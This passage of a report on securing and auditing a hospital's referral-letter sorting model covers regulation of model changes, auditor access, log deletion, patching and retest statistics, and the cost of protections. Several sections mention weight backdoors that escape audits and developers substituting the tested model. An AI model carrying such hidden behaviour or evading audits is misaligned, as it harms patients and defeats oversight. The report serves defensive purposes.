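3. A final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

The reports go through a single online platform to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations supporting open-source projects must report to the extent that they take part in developing a product.

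According to TechTarget, severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code into a product but exclude routine bugs and flaws patched before anyone exploits them. An attack like the one on LiteLLM in October would count as severe if the company supplied the package commercially in the EU. A report within 24 hours could have prompted other organisations to replace their stolen passwords, but it would not have stopped the downloads, since PyPI blocked that version in under two hours.

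These duties generally do not cover silent errors that involve no attacker, such as Anthropic's compiler bug, even if they affect far more answers than an attack would. The Act also excludes medical devices, which have their own rules. If the hospital's sorter counts as one, the Act would cover only the commercial products it runs on, such as the operating system.

The rest of the Act applies from December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a bill of materials in their technical files, but it has to cover only top-level dependencies. For the charting tool that installed fifty packages, the list might contain five. Manufacturers don't have to publish the list, so the hospital should ask for a complete one in its contracts.

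### How three regulated fields treat a change

Regulators also differ on what should happen when a tested system changes. For example, an upgrade to the serving program might leave the average score unchanged but alter 12 of 2,000 labels.

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a letter sorter as a medical device, and it normally has to submit a new application for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to get approval for several changes at once. The company submits a plan with its original application that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what effect they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying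 again.

For example, the plan could permit retraining on new letters every six months, provided that the number of urgent cases the model misses does not rise. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new submission. A plan is most useful for changes the company can foresee, which may not include an urgent security fix.

European medicines regulators take a stricter approach in their draft rules for AI in drug factories. *Annex 22*, written by EU regulators and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectors, covers critical uses, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A factory would have to document any change to the model, the system around it or the process, decide whether to test the model again, and fully justify any decision not to. It would also have to keep the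 test data and all test records, log the model's confidence in each test result where applicable, and have measures to detect unauthorised changes. Under these rules, a factory would have to give reasons for dismissing the 12 labels, even though the average was unchanged.

The draft accepts only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs, and it excludes language models from critical uses for that reason. This is the wrong technical distinction, because whether a model's outputs are repeatable depends largely on the stack it runs on. A language model at a temperature of zero on a batch-invariant server meets the draft's requirement, while an image classifier on an ordinary busy server may not, if its confidence scores count as outputs.

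Manufacturers object for other reasons. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, wants regulators to allow language models and other probabilistic models in critical uses if companies evaluate them rigorously. Drapeau adds that drug companies already validate processes that vary, such as tests that use living cells, by measuring the variation and setting limits on it. He thinks language models raise harder problems. A factory can't prove that its test cases weren't in training data it has never seen, and a high token probability doesn't mean a statement is true.

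His second point is weaker for a model that chooses among three labels. The hospital can check whether letters labelled "urgent" with 90% probability are urgent nine times out of ten. It can then send uncertain letters to a doctor, which the draft recommends considering when a model's confidence is very low.

The European Medicines Agency is reconsidering how the draft annex treats probabilistic models. *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), its announcement of a workshop held in June and July, lists questions for experts about how the annex could accommodate these models and which safeguards would be reliable enough. The draft had received about 1,300 comments. It was still a draft in early November, with a final text due by the end of the year.

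US banking regulators leave most of the decision to the banks. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It describes good practice as validating a model before first use, monitoring it afterwards, and keeping an inventory and adequate documentation. How often a bank repeats the validation depends on the model's purpose and on how often and how much the model changes. A bank could reasonably accept the 12 changed labels after a brief review if little money depended on them.

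The banking guidance is not enforceable, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI. Banks still have to choose suitable controls for language models, and regulators can act if weak management leads to unsafe practices. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, said the agencies would request information on how banks use generative AI. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described this request as planned.

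Of the three, only the FDA's approach clearly allows a product built on a language model. The Annex 22 draft excludes such models from critical work, and the banking guidance does not cover them.

### How much should an auditor be allowed to see?

The hospital's auditor can examine everything because the hospital has the weights. If a vendor owned the model, she might only be able to give the model letters and read the labels it returns.

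Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which shows them only a model's inputs and outputs. They describe two other kinds of access. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal values, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the code, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

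They argue for white-box access because questions alone cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would most alter the answer, instead of guessing. She can study parts of the model separately and fine-tune it to see whether harmful behaviour returns after a little training. She can also use information about training to work out where faults are likely. If she knew that the contractor had few letters about patients under 40, she would test the model on such letters first.

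White-box access is better than black-box access, but it doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find everything. Backdoors like those from Chen's and Goldwasser's teams can escape even an auditor who has the weights.

Developers give three reasons for refusing auditors access. They can't recall weights once somebody has copied them, so every auditor is a security risk. Training data and logs contain personal information. A competitor could also learn from the code and methods.

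Casper's team replies that the developer can keep the model on its own machines and let the auditor run tests through an interface that returns the model's internal numbers but not its weights. For more sensitive work, the auditor can use a secure room at the developer's offices. Contracts can bind the auditor to secrecy, as they do for accountants who see a company's unpublished accounts.

These arrangements answer most of the objection about theft, but a developer that runs the testing environment could put a different model in it. The auditor therefore also needs evidence that the tested model is the one customers use, such as attestation, a comparison of outputs or a zero-knowledge proof.

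Under the AI Act, public authorities can see the documentation and datasets of a high-risk system, but can demand its source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. Private auditors don't get these powers and depend on what their client's contract allows. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may also withhold code, data and methods from banks that buy their models, but it still recommends that banks understand a vendor model's design and check its results against actual outcomes.

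The access an auditor needs depends on what she is investigating. To explain one patient's label, she needs the hospital's records and a working replay, but may not need the model's weights. She does need the weights, along with the training history, to judge whether a vendor's model contains hidden behaviour, since she could learn very little about that from the labels alone.

### Keeping logs and deleting them

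The letters needed for a replay are also among the hospital's most private documents. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. People can also demand deletion in some circumstances, but not if the hospital is legally required to keep the data or needs it for a legal claim. Protecting privacy can slow an investigation even while the data still exists, as Anthropic's engineers found when looking for their three bugs.

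The hospital can reduce the conflict by not copying the letter into the log. It already has to keep medical records for years, so the log can point to the letter in the patient's file and hold only the configuration, the label and the probabilities. This works only if the file contains the exact text that reached the model. If a program converted the letter from a scan, the hospital should save the converted text there too.

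Replacing the letter with its hash doesn't solve the problem. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a letter is the right one, but can't recover the letter from it to rerun the model. The hash isn't anonymous either, because anyone who has the letter, or can guess its exact wording, can compute the same hash and find the patient's entry.

Removing a record from a chained log breaks every later hash, so the hospital makes deleted data unreadable instead. It encrypts each patient's entries with a separate key and computes the chain from the encrypted text. To delete a patient's entries, it destroys that patient's key and all its copies. The encrypted text stays in the log, and the chain remains valid.

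After that, nobody can rerun the model on the patient's letter. The hospital can still prove which configuration was running that day, and it can keep monthly counts of labels for each clinic and age group, as long as the groups are too large to identify anyone. An auditor could not tell from those counts why one 34-year-old had to wait eleven weeks, but could see that the model rarely marked letters about people of that age as urgent.

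## What does it cost to keep a tested model secure?

The hospital's records describe one exact configuration, and every security fix changes it. If staff leave every version unchanged, the test results stay valid, but attackers can use any flaw that becomes public later. Installing each fix closes the known flaws but leaves the hospital running a system that nobody has tested.

### Freeze or patch?

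The best argument for freezing is that many flaws can't harm a given system. For example, neither flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader endangers a server that loads only one safetensors file. Freezing also keeps out new malicious releases, such as those of LiteLLM.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows the risk of freezing software. The malware spread between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 34% of NHS trusts in England, and the health service estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost. Some scanners and other medical equipment ran old versions of Windows that only the manufacturers could update.

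Attackers can learn from a published fix where the hole was, so unpatched systems are in more danger once the fix is out. Small, frequent updates are also easier to test. If a model's labels change after a one-version update to a single package, staff know where to look. After two years without updates, they would have to change almost everything at once, which would make the cause harder to find.

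Security updates have also caused serious failures. In March 2026, attackers got into LiteLLM through an automatic update to a malicious version of a security scanner. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. Some customers had set the software to stay a version behind, but that setting didn't cover the kind of file that failed.

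Developers can sometimes avoid the choice by backporting, which means copying only the security fix into the old version. A hospital running an older version of vLLM would have got the security fixes from version 0.8.0 without that version's new sampling defaults and engine. But someone has to backport the fixes to every old version still in use. Debian does this routinely, yet it still listed the PyTorch packages in two of its releases as vulnerable.

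### What regulators say about security fixes

The FDA generally does not review changes made to a medical device solely to strengthen its security, although the manufacturer still has to validate them. An update that also changed the sampling settings would probably not qualify for this exemption. Since 2023, US law has also required makers of new devices that can connect to the internet to plan for fixing security flaws, and to release fixes for the most dangerous ones outside the regular schedule. A US manufacturer therefore can't blame the approval process for leaving a known flaw unfixed.

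From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply free security fixes, usually for at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must keep those fixes separate from new features. This would help the hospital with the commercial products its sorter runs on, but not with most software that volunteers give away. Under the draft rules for drug factories, manufacturers would have to justify even skipping a retest. None of these rules specifies how large a retest should be.

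### How many letters does a retest need?

The number of test letters, n, depends on the smallest fall in accuracy the hospital wants to catch, δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a fall of size δ. V measures how much random variation each letter adds to the comparison.

If the old and new versions sort different letters, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, then

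V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

For a fall from 90% to 89%, V is 0.09 + 0.0979 = 0.1879, and the hospital needs about 14,700 letters for each version.

If both versions sort the same letters, most of the variation cancels out, because a hard letter is hard for both. Then

V = d − δ²

where d is the share of letters that only one of the two versions gets right. If d is 3%, V is 0.0299 and about 2,350 letters are enough. In a fall of exactly one point, about 47 of them would go from right to wrong and 23 or 24 from wrong to right. The hospital won't know d until it has run both versions. If d turned out to be 10%, it would need about 7,800 letters.

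Xin and colleagues used this kind of paired comparison to check that their faster server was as accurate as SGLang's deterministic mode. On 1,319 mathematics problems, each server's accuracy was uncertain by about ±1.3 points. In one comparison with a Llama model, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between the servers was only −0.36 to +0.57 points.

With its existing 2,000 letters and a d of 3%, the hospital has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 1.1 percentage points. It would need far more letters to protect the urgent cases. If the versions disagree on 9% of urgent letters, the hospital needs about 275 urgent letters to detect a drop from 90% to 85% in the share the model identifies. If one letter in twenty is urgent, it would have to collect 5,500 letters in total.

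Labelling 2,350 new letters at two minutes each would take doctors 78 hours, but they can skip nearly all of it. When both versions give a letter the same label, they are either both right or both wrong, so that letter can't affect the difference between them. Staff can run both versions on unlabelled letters and give doctors only those with two different labels, without revealing which version chose which label. If 3% or 4% of the labels differ, doctors will need two to three hours to read the 70 to 94 letters. This shortcut measures only the difference between the versions, so it won't show whether both have become worse because family doctors now write differently.

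A small test can miss a large fall in accuracy, so finding no significant fall doesn't prove that the versions are equally good. The hospital should instead decide in advance what loss it would tolerate, say one point, and accept the patch only if the 95% interval for the change in accuracy excludes any larger loss. If the versions are equally accurate and d is 3%, about 2,350 letters again give an 80% chance of passing. Frequent patches also make false alarms more likely. With twelve independent tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%.

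### When the numbers match exactly

Many fixes, such as a correction to the code that receives letters over the network, don't change the model's arithmetic. The hospital can check this without statistics by running its 2,000 letters through the old and patched systems and comparing every token score. It runs the letters one at a time, on the same GPU and with the same date in the prompt. With only one letter in each batch, even an ordinary server should add the numbers in the same order both times. If every bit of the scores matches, the labels are all the same and there is no difference to estimate.

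This proves nothing about other letters. A longer one might use a kernel that the test never ran, and processing a letter in a batch with many others might change the rounding. Matching bits also don't show that the patch fixed the vulnerability or that the new package is free of malware.

Even servers with a deterministic mode need testing under realistic conditions. *Vosti* (2026) reports mismatched scores in both vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes in tests that varied the batch size, how the server divided long prompts, and how much earlier work it reused. Xin's team found that both modes passed all its tests at a temperature of zero, but the team compared only the first 16 tokens of each answer and varied fewer conditions. At higher temperatures, SGLang's answers changed in all 20 tests in which a neighbouring request used a different sampling method. The hospital should therefore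 test its server under the full range of conditions that occur in its own use.

### What the protections cost to run

Most published figures on keeping a model secure measure how much the protections slow it down. Slowdowns matter much more to large companies than to the hospital, which receives about 400 letters a day. If the model needs one second per letter, it runs for less than seven minutes a day, and making it ten times slower would raise that to a little over an hour.

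How much protected hardware slows a model varies widely, mainly because of software settings. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a paper from Confidential.ai, compares the same machine with protection on and off. With protection on, a model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. Another model, on a single GPU with standard software settings, ran 35% to 39% slower. The processor sends each kernel to the GPU through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds per kernel. In a test program that used 181 kernels per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the program bundled all its kernels into one command, protection made each step take 1.04 times as long.

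Losses were larger on a rented cloud machine. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found that protection reduced total output by 15% for a 7-billion-weight model and 17.5% for a 30-billion-weight one. They report the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the protected machine's output instead of the unprotected machine's. With protection, the larger model also reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. They advise reserving 15% to 25% more capacity.

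*EnclaveX* (2026) shows that the loss shrinks as batches and inputs grow on a newer Nvidia chip, the H200. But the loss can still be large for long letters with one-word answers when the model runs on several GPUs, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing the input. If the model fits on one GPU, the hospital should keep it there.

Cryptographic proofs have become cheap. *Sable* proves 4,096 tokens for a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. At the same rate per token, proving the hospital's daily post would take about two and a half hours of GPU time and cost about $6, although short proofs are less efficient. Storage and changes in the model's accuracy may matter more than the price. Each 4,096-token proof takes up about 140 MB, and the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models differed from the originals by up to 1.7 points on school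 mathematics, which is more than the one-point fall the retest was designed to catch.

*Sable* also reports that FlashProve, Anthropic's zero-knowledge system, handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion. By default, a proof checks only one output token, which would suit a classifier whose labels are single tokens.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a much faster method. The older zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-weight Llama model, while the new method's commitment and proof together took about 0.006 seconds. The new method is faster because it reveals only the numbers along a path through the network, so a single check could miss cheating elsewhere.

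| Protection | Extra cost | Measured on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable answers, tuned choice of kernels | 3.5–5.1% longer responses | 8-billion-weight Llama, one H100 | Xin and colleagues |
| Repeatable answers, SGLang's own mode | 39–49% longer responses | Same | Xin and colleagues |
| Repeatable answers, vLLM's and SGLang's own modes | 1.67–10.3 times as long per token | Two larger models on four H100s, some servers overloaded | Xin and colleagues |
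| Repeatable answers, fixed batch shape | 5.4–6.9% longer | Two Qwen3 models, batches of four | *BlockLock* |
| Same multiplication results on different GPUs | Multiplications take 2.4 times as long when writing, 5.6 times when reading | Compared with tensor cores | Cooper and colleagues |
| Error checks in training | 1.65% and 6.76% slower | Models with 1 and 0.6 billion weights, six A100s | Xia and colleagues |
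| Protected hardware, well configured | Under 1% to about 3% slower | One to eight B200s | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* |
| Protected hardware, rented | 15% and 17.5% less output | One H100 in a cloud | Wang and colleagues |
| Protected hardware, training | 10–13% slower | Eight B200s | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* |
| Proof that does not hide the weights | 41–50 times the time of the original computation | 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, one GPU | *Sable* |
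| Zero-knowledge proof | 71–93 times the GPU time of reading the text | FlashProve, large mixture-of-experts model | Song |
| Automated diagnosis of a silent error | About $30 per attempt | Reproduced bugs in vLLM and SGLang | Gu and colleagues |

The $30 pays for about four million input tokens and 300,000 output tokens from a language model, but not for the GPU or the engineer who first has to reproduce the bug. Three rival error checks that Xia's team tested slowed training of the same two models by 5.6% to 36.7%.

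### Who pays?

The sample-size formula doesn't include the number of users, so a hospital with 400 letters a day needs as many test letters as a national service with 400,000. The hospital takes about six days to receive the 2,350 letters required, and the national service takes less than ten minutes. Small organisations therefore pay far more per letter handled for the same assurance. Several hospitals could share the cost by running the same configuration and testing each patch together, but each would still need to check some of its own letters.

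Compliance has a similar fixed cost. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the requirements would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth €170,000. A supporting study put the cost of setting up a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. Both forecasts predate the final law. They suggest that a large medical company that already has a quality management system would pay much less than a hospital that built its own sorter.

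Unpaid maintainers do much of the security work on open-source packages. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers and so had an interest in the result, 60% of maintainers were unpaid. Depending on overworked volunteers can be dangerous. An attacker spent about two years helping the volunteer who maintained xz, a widely used compression tool, and gained the right to publish releases. The attacker then added a backdoor, which another engineer found in March 2024.

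Larger projects have paid engineers, but each new protection adds to their work. Gond and colleagues point out that batch-invariant serving requires a second set of kernels used only for determinism. Making those kernels fast would take separate work for each model and type of hardware.

Hubs and laboratories can often protect people at the lowest cost because they do the work once for everyone. Signing a model costs a publisher almost nothing and helps every user who checks the signature. A hub's scan covers every later download. But hubs and laboratories gain little directly when a hospital avoids an attack, so hospitals can't assume that someone upstream has done the work.

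### What the hospital should do first

The list starts with the cheap measures, which also block most of the attacks that criminals have actually carried out. The last three measures apply only if an outside company runs the model.

1. Put the model on a server with no internet access and no valuable keys. This might take a day or two, and it limits the damage from almost any malicious code. It doesn't protect the labels if someone has tampered with the weights.
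2. Fix every package and model file by its hash, keep local copies, and wait a few days before accepting new releases. The tools are free. Known flaws in the fixed versions stay open, and so does any malware that was already there.
3. Load only safetensors files and read the chat template, which takes minutes per model. This leaves backdoors hidden in the weights.
4. Test the exact version that will run, including its compression and compiler, and save the scores. The hospital already has 2,000 labelled letters, so the main cost is staff time. A backdoor with a secret trigger will still pass.
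5. Retest after every fix. If attackers can reach the flaw and are already using it, doctors should sort the letters by hand until the patched system is ready. Otherwise the retest takes a few hours per fix. This leaves open any flaw that nobody has reported yet.
6. Switch on a batch-invariant mode if the server has one. The hospital can afford the lost speed, and staff can then trace a changed label to its cause. This doesn't keep attackers out.
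7. Mix letters with known labels into the post that goes to the hosting company. This costs very little, but a company that diverts only a small share of letters can escape notice.
8. Pay for protected hardware and check its attestation reports. The company could still attack the machine physically, and an intruder could exploit a flaw in the software after it starts.
9. Ask for cryptographic proofs only if the hospital can trust neither the company nor the chip makers. A proof would show that the agreed model produced the label, even if that model contained a backdoor from the start.
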